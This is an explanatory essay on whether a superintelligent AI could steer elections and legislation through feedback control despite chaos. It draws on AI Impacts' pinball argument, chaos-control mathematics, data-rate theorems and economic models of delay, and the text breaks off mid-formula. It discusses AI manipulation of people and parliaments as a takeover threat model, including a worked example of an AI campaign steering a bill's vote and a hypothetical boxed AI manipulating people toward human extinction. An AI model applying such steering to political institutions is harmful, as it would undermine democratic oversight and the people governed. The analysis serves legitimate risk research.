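# Can an AI steer a political system by feedback instead of long-range prediction?

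## The argument from chaos and the reply from feedback

Some writers on AI risk fear that a superintelligence, an AI that reasons far better than any human, could manipulate elections, laws and governments for its own ends. Sceptics answer that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to plan that far ahead, however clever. The usual reply is that an AI doesn't need to plan far ahead if it can use feedback control, which means repeatedly observing a system and correcting it. A driver keeps a car in its lane this way, without forecasting every bump and gust.

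The sceptics start from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force and every position in nature, and concluded that it would see the whole future. Nobody can measure a starting position exactly, but according to *Chaos at fifty* in Physics Today, physicists assumed until the 19th century that approximate knowledge of the start gives approximate knowledge of the end. That assumption had worked well for the planets, but it fails for the weather. The physics organisation AIP quotes an authority who wrote in 1957 of an "effective time barrier" to detailed forecasts, since disturbances too small to observe can grow into large weather systems within days. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found the same behaviour in a model of just three equations.

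### Twelve bounces

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) turned this into an argument about AI. The essay opens an investigation for the research group AI Impacts. Its clearest worked example is Jeffrey Heninger's game of pinball, which AI Impacts published separately. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

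Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart. They strike the same disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved they leave at slightly different angles. A ball that arrives off-centre by a distance b meets the surface at an angle θ given by b = R sin θ, where R is the disk's radius, so db = R cos θ dθ. A bounce turns the path by 2θ, so the two paths separate at an angle of 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which is never less than (2L/R) db. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Five is this system's growth factor a, the number by which an uncorrected deviation grows in one step.

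An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while another, launched with that tiny difference, missed it altogether. After another bounce or two, the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. Quantum mechanics rules out a usefully more precise launch, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces.

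Better instruments extend the forecast very little. With a camera that locates the ball to a tenth of a millimetre, we can predict about three bounces. A camera a million times more precise, which could locate the ball to within the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine more. But these figures assume that nobody touches the ball after the launch.

### From pinball to people

The sceptical argument, as Heninger and Johnson and a companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), develop it, goes roughly like this:

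1. Every measurement, theory and computation carries some error, and thermal noise and quantum effects put a floor under it.
2. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so each further stretch of forecast costs a multiple of the precision that the last one did. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days; past that point historical averages for the place do better.
3. High skill at many tasks requires predicting what each possible action would lead to. Where chaos rules out the prediction, it also puts a low ceiling on the skill.
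4. Human brains are at least partly chaotic. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and their errors typically start to multiply in under a second.
5. So a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate a person by simulating them and choosing the words that work best, and harder still to keep "precise, long-term control" over them.

The first two steps are solid physics. The fourth is much weaker, and the authors admit it: whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic is an open question, and neurons also behave non-chaotically in other circumstances. People are plainly predictable about many things. AI Impacts also leaves room for statistical prediction, in which a forecaster cannot say what one person will do but can say what most people like them tend to do. For a politician counting votes that is often the useful kind. (It can fail too, if the statistics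 themselves drift unpredictably.)

The argument from chaos does defeat a plan that depends on predicting a long chain of events. AI Impacts gives the example of a boxed AI that says something to slightly alter your tone of voice with the next person you meet, starting a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends in machines killing everyone. Such a plan would fail because some step in the chain has to involve something chaotic, which the AI couldn't predict. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on a scenario like this.

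The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument about leadership. They argue that the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AI tools for short-term work, such as engineering, coding or analysis. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. To win, the first would need an advantage in long-range strategy, which they doubt exists. As the horizon lengthens, forecasting at first gets harder and skill matters more. Eventually the system becomes so unpredictable that the best available forecast is a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence helps little.

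In cognitive tests that the Swedish army gives its recruits, doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman read this as a sign that long-range work rewards intelligence less, but the data are weak evidence for that. AI Impacts points out that if leaders also need charisma, and voters and boards select for it, leaders' average test scores will fall even where intelligence helps at every level. Scores within the human range are also weak evidence about a mind far outside it. AI Impacts, though otherwise sceptical, finds it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

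A more mathematical objection is that chaos erases the effect of the starting point when a system is confined, so that it keeps returning to the same set of possible conditions and settles into a fixed long-run pattern. Money, resources and technology are not confined in that way on any timescale that matters here. Economies have grown for a long time without settling, and an actor who gathers resources early may keep the advantage however the weather varies in between. Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which follows a trend that a fairly simple model captures about as well as any model can, and a chaotic part, which amounts to noise over the long run. Noise harms complex rules more than simple ones, so in the long run, how well someone forecasts depends on the predictable part.

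That is a fair answer about forecasting, but a weaker one about power, because an actor can exploit a trend that everybody sees by moving faster or more often than the others. Barak and Edelman had already granted that AI would excel at short tasks whose results someone can check, and feedback turns one long task into a series of short ones. On this view, their case now rests on their other argument, that the humans on the opposing side would have short-term AI as well.

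### Watch, act, correct

Near the end of its pinball argument, AI Impacts acknowledges that professional players do well at real pinball. They avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps that score points and return it to the flippers. AI Impacts takes this as proof that chaos limits skill, since even experts avoid it. Critics see it as ordinary competence. They argue that the 12-bounce limit applies to a spectator and doesn't determine how high a player can score. A player could also score more by putting a magnet under the table.

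Feedback removes the need for a long forecast, but each correction has to arrive in time. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within 0.1 mm and the magnet can nudge it after every bounce. Each nudge leaves an error of about 0.1 mm, which grows to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, when the magnet corrects it again. This can continue indefinitely without anyone forecasting more than one bounce ahead. If the nudge comes three bounces late, the error has reached 12.5 mm and the ball still hits the right disk, but after four bounces the error is over 6 cm and the ball misses.

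The critics' favourite real example comes from fusion research. The hot plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic vessel, is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple, very fast control systems hold it in place. From examples like this, the critics argue more generally that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that acts a thousand times a second can manage with crude forecasts and weak interventions, while one that acts once a month needs a good forecast, a very strong intervention, or both. In the extreme case of Kapitza's pendulum, a rod balances upside down with no sensing at all, as long as its pivot vibrates quickly enough. Physicists have controlled chaotic systems in the laboratory with small, timed corrections, and economists have modelled how far control can replace forecasts.

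The critics also say that if the premises of the argument from chaos showed that a superintelligence cannot plan, they would show that humans cannot plan either, which is false. To conclude that an AI could do little better than humans, the sceptic also has to show that humans have already found nearly all the usable regularity in the world and that there is no way around the chaotic parts. Nobody has shown this. But the critics haven't shown how much regularity is left to find in politics, or that an AI could find it.

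The idea of controlling what one cannot predict is older than chaos theory. The mathematician John von Neumann, who ran an early computer project at Princeton, listed weather modification as a possible result of the research when he applied for funds for the first computer forecasts in 1950, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022). The physicist Freeman Dyson heard him lecture on it around that time. As Dyson remembered the plan, a computer would sort the atmosphere into stable regions, which meteorologists could predict, and unstable ones, which they could control. Aircraft with smoke generators would warm or cool the air where a small push would have the most effect, and weather control would be routine by the 1960s. The words often attributed to von Neumann, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control," are Dyson's summary of the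 idea, as Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* explains.

Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong because he did not know about chaos. A small push to a chaotic flow usually moves it into another, equally unpredictable chaotic flow. That is true of a single push, but in 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tested repeated pushes on Lorenz's three equations. The solution to these equations traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing and flipping to the other at irregular intervals. ThatsMaths reports that every eight steps, Miyoshi and Sun ran three slightly different short-range forecasts. If any of them predicted a flip, they nudged the system by a tiny amount. The system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time.

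So a chaotic system can be steerable with weak pushes and short forecasts. But the experiment is about as easy as such a test could be, because the model has only three variables and its equations are known, while nobody knows the equations for a parliament. Even then, the system could be on the wrong wing for up to a fifth of the time, and in politics that time might include the week of a vote.

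The two camps disagree less about the weather than their tone suggests. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control it, by seeding clouds for instance, if they adjust their inputs every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty. The camps disagree about whether human affairs can be controlled the same way. The adjustments also can't stop, because a controller that loses contact for longer than the system takes to drift loses its influence. One reader of the pinball debate remarked that a person might need only a long walk in the country to escape an AI's influence.

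### Three different goals

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three goals an AI might have in steering a political system. The first is to keep the system within a range, such as no new tax on a certain industry, whatever else the legislature does. The second is to bring it to one chosen state, such as having a bill with specific clauses signed by June. The third is only to disrupt it, so that a rival government cannot pass anything.

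The plasma, butterfly's wing and professional pinball examples all involve keeping a system within a range. Many paths will do, and the controller only has to notice when the system nears the edge. In the boxed AI example, the AI tries to reach one chosen state through a chain of consequences, without any correction. The two sides therefore draw their best examples from different tasks, and success at keeping a system within a range, which is easier, is poor evidence about whether a controller can bring it to a chosen state.

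Disruption is the easiest goal, because it requires no specific outcome and a chaotic system amplifies almost any disturbance. But being able to wreck a treaty negotiation does not show that an actor could write the treaty. Political institutions add to this difference in difficulty. Where a change in the law needs the consent of several veto players (a second chamber, a president, a court), any one of them can block it, so an actor that wants the change must win over all of them.

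### Steering a bill

A bill needs 51 votes out of 100, and the vote is three weeks away. The state of this system is how each member leans and how firmly. An open-loop campaign fixes its advertisements, donations and speeches on the first day and carries them out without looking at the results. A closed-loop campaign checks where the members stand every evening and uses what it finds to choose the next day's move. Its sensors are the party whip's tally of voting intentions, the polls and perhaps a leaked memo. Its levers are whatever can change a member's mind, such as an amendment, a donation or a hundred calls from the home district.

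The loop delay is the time between a member beginning to waver and a corrective step taking effect. It includes the time it takes for the wavering to show up in some sensor, for somebody to decide what to do, and for the lever to work on the member. Faster thinking shortens the decision, but it doesn't bring forward the next poll or make a senator answer the phone.

In an invented example, three supporters of a bill begin to doubt it, and the number of doubters grows by a factor of 1.3 a day. A campaign that responds within a day has about four members to win back. After five days it has eleven. If the campaign can win back only five members in the time available (control engineers would call this limit its control authority), it saves the bill by responding within a day and loses it by waiting five. With a growth factor below one, doubts would fade by themselves, but so would the effects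 of the campaign's own small interventions, and it would have to keep intervening to produce a lasting change.

Unlike pinballs, the members can also notice that someone is trying to influence them, and resent it. The bill's opponents have a whip's tally too, along with their own means of influence and very possibly an AI. Whether an AI could steer a real political system by feedback depends on what it can observe of the system's state, how quickly it can detect and respond to changes, what means of influence it has, and who opposes it.

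## Mathematical results on replacing forecasts with feedback

Physicists and mathematicians have worked out in detail how far feedback can replace prediction. Their results support the reply to the argument from chaos by showing that a controller can hold some chaotic systems steady with weak corrections and no long-range forecast. To do this, the controller mainly needs time to wait and information about the system.

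### Small nudges at the right moment

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, published the best-known method. It relies on a surprising property of chaotic motion. A chaotic system never settles down, but its motion contains infinitely many repeating patterns, which mathematicians call periodic orbits. All of them are unstable. A system exactly on one of them would repeat it forever, but the slightest deviation grows. Left alone, the system comes close to one pattern, follows it for a while, drifts off and later comes close to another. The method makes one of these patterns stable:

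1. Record the system for long enough to find some of its repeating patterns, and choose the most useful one. This takes no equations, only a long series of measurements of a single quantity.
2. Estimate from the data how fast deviations from that pattern grow, and how far the pattern shifts when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait, without intervening, until the system comes close to the pattern by itself.
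4. Measure the offset, and change the setting by just enough to cancel the growth of the offset over the next step.
5. Measure again and repeat. If a disturbance pushes the system too far away, go back to waiting.

In a system with several variables, the nudge only has to cancel the part of the deviation that grows, because the rest shrinks on its own.

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, a long review of the field, explain the method with the logistic map, a one-line equation that can serve as a crude model of an animal population:

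x(next) = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, such as a population as a share of its maximum, and r is the adjustable setting. At r = 3.8, x varies chaotically. The value x = 0.7368 repeats exactly, which makes it the simplest repeating pattern. It is unstable because a small offset d from it becomes about −1.8d at the next step, a growth factor of 1.8 with a change of sign. Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value of x by about 0.194 Δr. Cancelling the offset therefore requires 0.194 Δr = 1.8d, or Δr ≈ 9.28d.

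Suppose x comes within 0.001 of the target, at 0.7378. The controller raises r by a quarter of one percent, from 3.8 to 3.8093. The next value of x misses the target by only 0.000008, and the next adjustment can be more than a hundred times smaller. Without the first adjustment, x would miss the target by 0.0018 after one step, 0.0032 after two and 0.033 after six. It would be at 0.52 by the ninth step and 0.19 by the eleventh.

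The same nudge achieves nothing when x is far from the target, so a controller limited to small nudges can succeed, but it has to wait until x comes close and can't choose when that happens. If r may change by at most 0.01, the controller can act only when x is within about 0.001 of 0.7368. If x spent equal time in every part of its range, from about 0.18 to 0.95, that would happen roughly once in 360 steps. Halving the permitted nudge doubles the average wait, and the wait grows faster in the two-variable systems that Ott and colleagues analysed.

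Noise makes control intermittent. Ott and colleagues added random disturbances to 1,500-step simulations of the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of a chaotic system. The system stayed near the target most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos. Weaker noise made the bursts rarer, which matters because frequent bursts would make the method useless.

Ott and colleagues point out that sensitivity to small changes, which is an obstacle to control in the argument from chaos, can also be a great advantage. In a system that already repeats itself stably, a small nudge produces only a small change. A chaotic system contains many patterns of behavior, and a controller can switch between them with small nudges. But the controller can only choose patterns that the system already contains. By analogy, an AI with little influence over a parliament might hold its parties in a bargain that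 they keep drifting into, but the method offers no way to get them into one that they never come near.

The physicist William Ditto and two co-workers gave the first laboratory demonstration in the same year, using a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. They needed no equations for the ribbon's motion to hold it, though chaotic, in a pattern that repeated every cycle, then in one that repeated every second cycle, and to switch between the two at will. Boccaletti and colleagues list later successes with lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction, a rabbit heart and a slice of brain tissue. As of 2000, they still called the control of patterns spread out in space an open question, with turbulent flow among the hoped-for applications. An electorate is arguably more like a turbulent flow than a ribbon, because it consists of millions of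 people who influence their neighbours.

### Reaching a target sooner

A controller that cannot wait can make use of the way small deviations grow. In the logistic example, a shift of 0.001 grew to more than 0.2 in nine steps. A controller that knows where each small shift leads can choose one that quickly takes the system to a distant state. *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) introduced this technique, called targeting, and derived a formula for the time it takes. In numerical tests, it worked even with a little noise or a slightly wrong model. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first experimental confirmation in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*.

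Targeting can greatly shorten the time a system takes to reach a chosen state. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) describes a case in which a system that would typically take 10¹⁰ time units to come near the target by itself got there in about 10. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a double rotor that receives regular kicks, a mechanical system with four variables in which errors grow in two independent directions. Reaching the target took as few as 12 steps on average, compared with 10,000 or more without targeting.

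But targeting still requires some forecasting. The controller has to predict where each possible nudge would lead, either over the whole path to the target or at least until its next chance to correct. Holding the logistic map at its fixed point takes a one-step forecast, repeated at each step. Moving it to another state in nine steps with a single nudge takes a nine-step forecast, and an error in the nudge grows as fast as the nudge's effect. Feedback therefore replaces less of the forecasting when the goal is to reach one chosen state than when it is to stay within a range.

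The original method also fails if the system changes faster than the controller can measure, compute and act. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, avoided this by calculating each nudge one or more cycles before it was due. Their controller therefore has to forecast over its own reaction time.

### One bit of observation for one bit of control

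How much can observation add to what a controller could do blind? In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a system can be in several states x with probabilities p(x), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A controller that makes the system's behaviour more certain reduces this number. The theorem compares the reduction that feedback can achieve, ΔH_closed, with the best reduction that open-loop control can achieve, ΔH_open:

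ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

The last term, I, is the mutual information, which measures how much the controller's observation reveals about the state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best controller that observes nothing.

Touchette and Lloyd's example has two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. A lamp in a closed room works the same way if its only control is a button that switches it from on to off or from off to on. Someone outside wants the lamp off but has no idea whether it is on. Pressing the button blindly leaves the chances at 50–50, so open-loop control removes none of the uncertainty. Looking through the keyhole gives the person one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the lamp is off.

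If the person instead has a poor view and judges the lamp correctly only 90% of the time, looking provides about 0.53 bits of information. Acting on that information leaves the lamp off with 90% probability, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. No other way of using the button leaves less uncertainty.

A controller can need less information about a system when it has a more powerful way to act on it. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare open-loop control, which acts without measuring the system's state, to a hand brake, which works whatever the car is doing. The political equivalent might be the power to dissolve an assembly, which requires much less knowledge of the members than persuading them one at a time.

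The theorem also explains why feedback works where long forecasts fail. Chaos keeps creating uncertainty. When every available nudge leaves the system chaotic, as in the Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method, nudging without measurement cannot remove that uncertainty. The controller has to take in information at least as fast as the chaos creates uncertainty, which is about 0.85 bits a step near the logistic map's fixed point (the base-2 logarithm of 1.8). In the pinball example the rate is 2.3 bits a bounce, so the 20 or so extra bits from the far more precise camera are used up in fewer than nine bounces, while a cheap camera that records the ball after every bounce keeps supplying new ones.

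This limit applies to any controller, however intelligent. An AI may extract more information from a poll than a human analyst would, but no more than the poll contains. Intelligence and background knowledge also help by reducing the uncertainty a controller starts with, for example if it already knows how a senator tends to vote. The theorem doesn't guarantee successful control, because a bit of information about the wrong senator may be worthless, and a controller can make an outcome more certain without making it the outcome it wanted. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

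### When short forecasts are worth more than long ones

Chaos control assumes that small corrections have no drawbacks, but in politics, changing course usually does. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, studied this problem with an economic model to find out whether people who must plan for an uncertain future are right to ask for better long-range forecasts.

In Millner and Heyen's model, an agent chooses a number X in each period, such as a firm's output. The best choice, θ, differs from period to period, and the agent is uncertain about it. The agent loses ½(X − θ)² for being wrong and ½α(change in X)² for moving. Because the loss from moving depends on the square of the change, it is ten times as large for one jump of ten units as for ten moves of one unit. An early warning is therefore valuable, since it lets the agent move gradually. Every period also brings new forecasts of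 all future periods, and Millner and Heyen can set the accuracy of the forecasts separately at each range.

The agent's best policy is a weighted average of its present position and the values of θ it expects in each period to come. The cost parameter α sets the weights. If the agent discounts the future by 5% a period, an α of 0.1 puts about 84% of the weight on the period just starting and 7% on the next. An α of 3 puts 58% on the agent's present position, 19% on the period just starting, 11% on the next, and less than 0.05% on the tenth period after the current one. Millner and Heyen regard 3 as already a fairly large cost, because an agent that faces it follows less than a tenth of the variation in θ.

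Evaluating a slightly better long-range forecast on its own can overstate its value, because the agent will receive better forecasts as the event approaches. If those later forecasts are ignored, improving long-range forecasts can look most worthwhile, since there is more uncertainty to remove and a longer warning makes adjustment easier. If uncertainty grows quickly enough with distance to outweigh the discounting, the longest-range forecasts look the most valuable to improve.

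Millner and Heyen gave the agent a fixed total of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different ranges. In their main example, the agent put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead. It put very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when moving was extremely expensive. With accurate short-range forecasts, the agent learns about the near future and also corrects the errors of earlier long-range ones.

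So higher adjustment costs make long-range accuracy relatively more important, but in these examples short-range accuracy still matters more. Long-range accuracy is the more important of the two when the agent cannot adjust at all after its decision. The American Economic Association's summary *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of a farmer who cannot change crops a couple of months after planting. Some political decisions, such as appointing a judge for life, resemble planting, but campaigners can change their approach every day before the appointment.

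A more serious limitation for steering is that the model assumes the agent's choices don't affect the environment it is adapting to. Millner and Heyen say that it therefore applies better to individuals and firms than to large actors whose own actions change what is uncertain. They think it suits a town preparing for climate change but not the world trying to prevent it. The model also fits an AI that adapts its business to whatever laws a parliament passes, but it offers only an analogy for an AI that tries to decide which laws pass.

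### Assumptions that politics may not meet

For large political decisions, the most doubtful assumption is that the same situation keeps coming back. The Ott-Grebogi-Yorke method needs the situation to recur, both to learn how the system behaves near the target and to get a chance to act. An experimenter can run a ribbon through as many cycles as necessary, but a country elects a government only every few years, with different candidates and with voters who remember the last campaign. Nobody has shown that a political system returns close to its earlier states, and a war or a new party can change how the whole system responds. Routine politics is more promising because committee votes, fundraising appeals and the daily news recur often enough for a controller to learn what usually happens next.

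Larger measurement errors make feedback control less precise. In the logistic example, if the controller misreads x by a small amount, the next offset is about 1.8 times that amount, and no choice of nudges can hold the system more tightly than that. A vote count is nearly exact but arrives after the decision. Polls and whips' tallies arrive earlier but contain errors, some deliberate, because people can hide what they think.

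The calculations also assume that a lever has a known effect each time, though the estimate doesn't have to be exact. With a growth factor of 1.8, deviations still shrink if the lever consistently delivers between about 45% and 155% of the expected effect. If its effect is equal and opposite to the one expected, the deviation grows by a factor of 3.6 a step, compared with 1.8 with no lever. A political message can backfire like this, particularly when its audience suspects manipulation. None of these models includes an opponent who notices the nudges and adapts to them.

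## Mathematical results on how much observation is needed, and how soon

The examples so far gave the controller a fresh and fairly exact observation at every step. Political actors often have to work with less. One equation is enough to calculate what they lose:

x(next) = a · x + u + w

Here x is the deviation from the controller's target, for instance the gap in percentage points between actual support for a measure and the level the controller wants. As before, a is the growth factor, above 1 if uncorrected deviations grow and below 1 if they fade. The controller's action is u, and w is a random shock, such as an unforeseen scandal. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) applies the same equation to monetary policy, with inflation as x and the interest rate as u.

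### One bit a month

Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere within a certain interval. By the next step, growth has stretched that interval by a factor of a. A report of R bits can distinguish 2^R cases, so it can tell the controller which of 2^R equal pieces of the interval x is in. The controller's uncertainty therefore grows by a factor of a and shrinks by a factor of 2^R at each step. To keep it from growing without limit, the controller needs

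R > log₂(a)

Control engineers call this the data-rate theorem. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace it to work by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul on systems without random shocks. Later authors extended that work to systems with random shocks.

The required rate is low. If deviations double every month, a is 2 and the controller needs slightly more than one bit a month. If they grow by 10% a month, one yes-or-no answer every seven months is enough.

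Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example with a = 1.5 and shocks of at most 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether x is above zero, and the controller always pushes x by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If x is between 0 and 2, growth and the shock take it to between −0.5 and 3.5, and the push brings it back to between −2 and 2. The same happens in reverse on the negative side, so x stays within 2 of the target.

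With more data, the controller could keep x within a smaller limit. Two bits a step would lower the limit from 2 to 0.8, and three bits would lower it to about 0.62. It can't fall below 0.5, the size of the largest shock, because the controller learns of each shock only after it has happened. When the data rate is barely sufficient, the limit can be very large. If a were 1.99 in this example, one bit a step would still keep x bounded, but the limit would be 100 in either direction.

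Real shocks have no guaranteed maximum, so sooner or later one will push the deviation x outside any fixed range, and a controller whose reports always answer the same question will then lose track of it. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) solves this with a controller that occasionally uses a report to check whether x is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds x, then resumes. The paper proves that the smallest sufficient number of different messages per step is the whole-number part of the growth factor a, plus one. A yes-or-no answer is therefore enough for any growth factor below 2. At exactly 2, the controller needs three possible messages, unless their number can vary from step to step, in which case an average of slightly more than one bit is enough.

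Steering a system with several growing deviations requires the sum of the data rates needed for each one. A hundred deviations that each double monthly require just over 100 bits a month, about as much data as a dozen letters of text. A newspaper article about a parliament contains far more, so the amount of data is rarely the obstacle to steering.

### Errors and gaps in the reports

However, the reports must be accurate, and they must arrive. Suppose support for a measure has a growth factor of 2 a month and typical shocks of one percentage point. An exact monthly poll would let the controller keep the typical deviation to one point. If the poll has a typical random error of three points, the typical deviation is 5.3 points, even if the controller weighs each new poll against what the earlier ones implied in the best possible way. Each poll then supplies about 1.03 bits, barely more than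 the theorem requires. Real polls also have systematic errors, which this calculation leaves out.

Missing reports can do more damage than inaccurate ones. Suppose instead that the monthly report is exact but sometimes fails to arrive, at random. Each time a report is missing, the deviation doubles uncorrected, so its square quadruples. If one report in ten is missing, the average squared deviation is 1.7 times what it would be with no reports missing. If one in five is missing, it is five times that baseline. If one in four or more is missing, the average squared deviation grows without limit.

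Sahai and Mitter explain why Shannon's capacity, the usual measure of a communication channel, overstates how useful a channel is for control. Shannon's capacity is the rate at which a channel can carry information reliably if the receiver can wait. A controller can't wait, because errors grow until it corrects them. The chance that it is still wrong about an old report has to fall faster than the consequences of the mistake grow. Sahai and Mitter call the rate at which a channel can carry information under this stricter condition its anytime capacity.

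A controller also needs more data if it doesn't know the growth factor, a, exactly. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2018) derives the minimum rate for this case. If the controller knows only that a is between 1.65 and 2.35, the formula gives about 1.28 bits a step, compared with 1.23 bits if it knew that a had the worst value, 2.35. If a could differ from the central estimate by 1 or more in either direction, no amount of data is enough for the controllers studied in the paper. Even if such a controller saw the deviation exactly, its correction could miss by as much as the deviation itself. A controller that learned the growth factor as it went along could do better if the factor stayed the same for long enough.

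The equation also assumes that a deviation of ten points behaves like a deviation of one point, only larger. Politics may not work that way, since a small revolt in a party can fade while a large one brings down its leader. Kawan and Yüksel point out that such straight-line approximations work well near a target, but hardly at all for returning a system to it from every possible starting point. So the theorem is better evidence that an AI could keep a stable majority together than that it could rebuild one after a collapse.

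### The cost of delay

Late reports are a much more serious problem than scarce ones. With no delay, the controller sees x and chooses u = −a · x to cancel it, so only the new shock w remains. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, derived the same result for economic policy, where even the best rule cannot remove the unpredictable part of each shock.

Now let the controller see the state d steps late. When it acts, the last d shocks are already at work but no sensor has reported them. The newest of these will have grown by a factor of a when the action takes effect, the one before it by a², and the oldest by a^d. The next shock comes on top of them. If the shocks are independent and have variance σ², the variance that no controller can remove is

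σ² · (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d))

With a = 2, the multiplier in brackets is 1 with no delay, 5 with a delay of one step, 21 with two and 85 with three. The typical deviation is the square root of the variance, so a delay of three months makes it about nine times as large. A controller that would typically miss its target for support by about one point without the delay misses by about nine points with it. More frequent or more detailed reports don't help if they all arrive three months late, and a more intelligent controller does no better unless it can foresee the shocks.

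The table gives the smallest typical deviation that a controller can achieve, as a multiple of the typical shock.

| Growth factor per step | No delay | 1 step late | 3 steps late | 6 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 73.9 |

When deviations fade by themselves, delay does little harm, but feedback also helps little. When deviations grow quickly, each extra step of delay multiplies the error by almost the factor by which deviations grow in one step. The harm therefore depends on how long the delay is compared with the time a deviation takes to double. A legislature that takes a month to respond may be easy to steer on an issue where opinion shifts over years, but impossible to steer during a scandal that doubles in size every few days.

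Kostina and colleagues extend their result on the minimum number of messages to systems with constant delays. Control is still possible in this model, in the sense that deviations stay within some bound, but the bound may be too wide to be politically useful.

### Forecasting as far as the loop delay

A controller that uses feedback still has to predict, but only as far ahead as the loop delay. It has to work out from an old report where the system is now and where it will be when the action takes effect.

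A controller that skips this calculation can make matters worse. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.3 a day, as in the earlier example of the wavering members, and reports arrive one day late. The controller treats each report as current and applies the full correction, −1.3 times the reported figure. Starting at 10, the deviation then runs 13, 4, −12, −20, −11, 12, 30, and the swings keep widening. On the third day the deviation is down to 4, but the controller responds to the previous day's 13 and applies another large correction.

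A short-range predictor inside the control loop prevents the swings. This model starts from the latest report, applies the growth since then and adds the effects of the controller's own recent actions. In the same example, when the first report gives a deviation of 10, the predictor calculates that the deviation is now 13, and the controller pushes by −16.9, which brings it to 0. A controller without a predictor could also avoid the swings by responding more gently, but only if growth is slow. With a one-step delay and a growth factor of 2 or more, no response that is a fixed multiple of the latest report keeps the deviation within bounds.

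Markets can overreact to old information in the same way. Chatelain and Ralf discuss the cobweb model, which the economist Mordecai Ezekiel set out in 1938. In this model, producers use this season's price to decide how much to supply next season. If they respond too strongly, a surplus of 10, for example, becomes a shortage of 12 and then a surplus of 14.4, even though every producer is reacting sensibly to the latest price.

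A predictor's errors grow with the delay because more unforeseen shocks arrive and any mistake in the model compounds. If the true growth factor is 2 per month and the predictor uses 1.8, it underestimates a deviation by 10% after one month and by 27% after three.

With a growth factor of 2 and a delay of three months, foreseeing half the variance of every shock would cut the multiplier from 85 to about 42. Shortening the delay to two months would instead cut it to 21. Matching that through prediction would require foreseeing three quarters of the variance. An AI might both predict better and act sooner, although faster thinking shortens only part of the delay.

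### When a correction makes things worse

If deviations fade by themselves, it may be better not to act. The economist Milton Friedman examined this problem in *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability* (1953). *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) summarises his argument that a policy against economic fluctuations has to match them in timing and size. Friedman expected long and variable delays before the authorities respond (the "inside lag") and before their response affects the economy (the "outside lag"). Together, these lags make up the loop delay.

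According to Peston, Friedman's argument rests on the correlation between the effects of a policy and what would have happened without it. The condition follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. Let X be the fluctuation without the policy, with standard deviation σ_X, and let Y be the effect of the policy, with standard deviation σ_Y. If ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the outcome is

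Var(X + Y) = σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

The policy reduces fluctuations only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

ρ < −σ_Y / (2σ_X)

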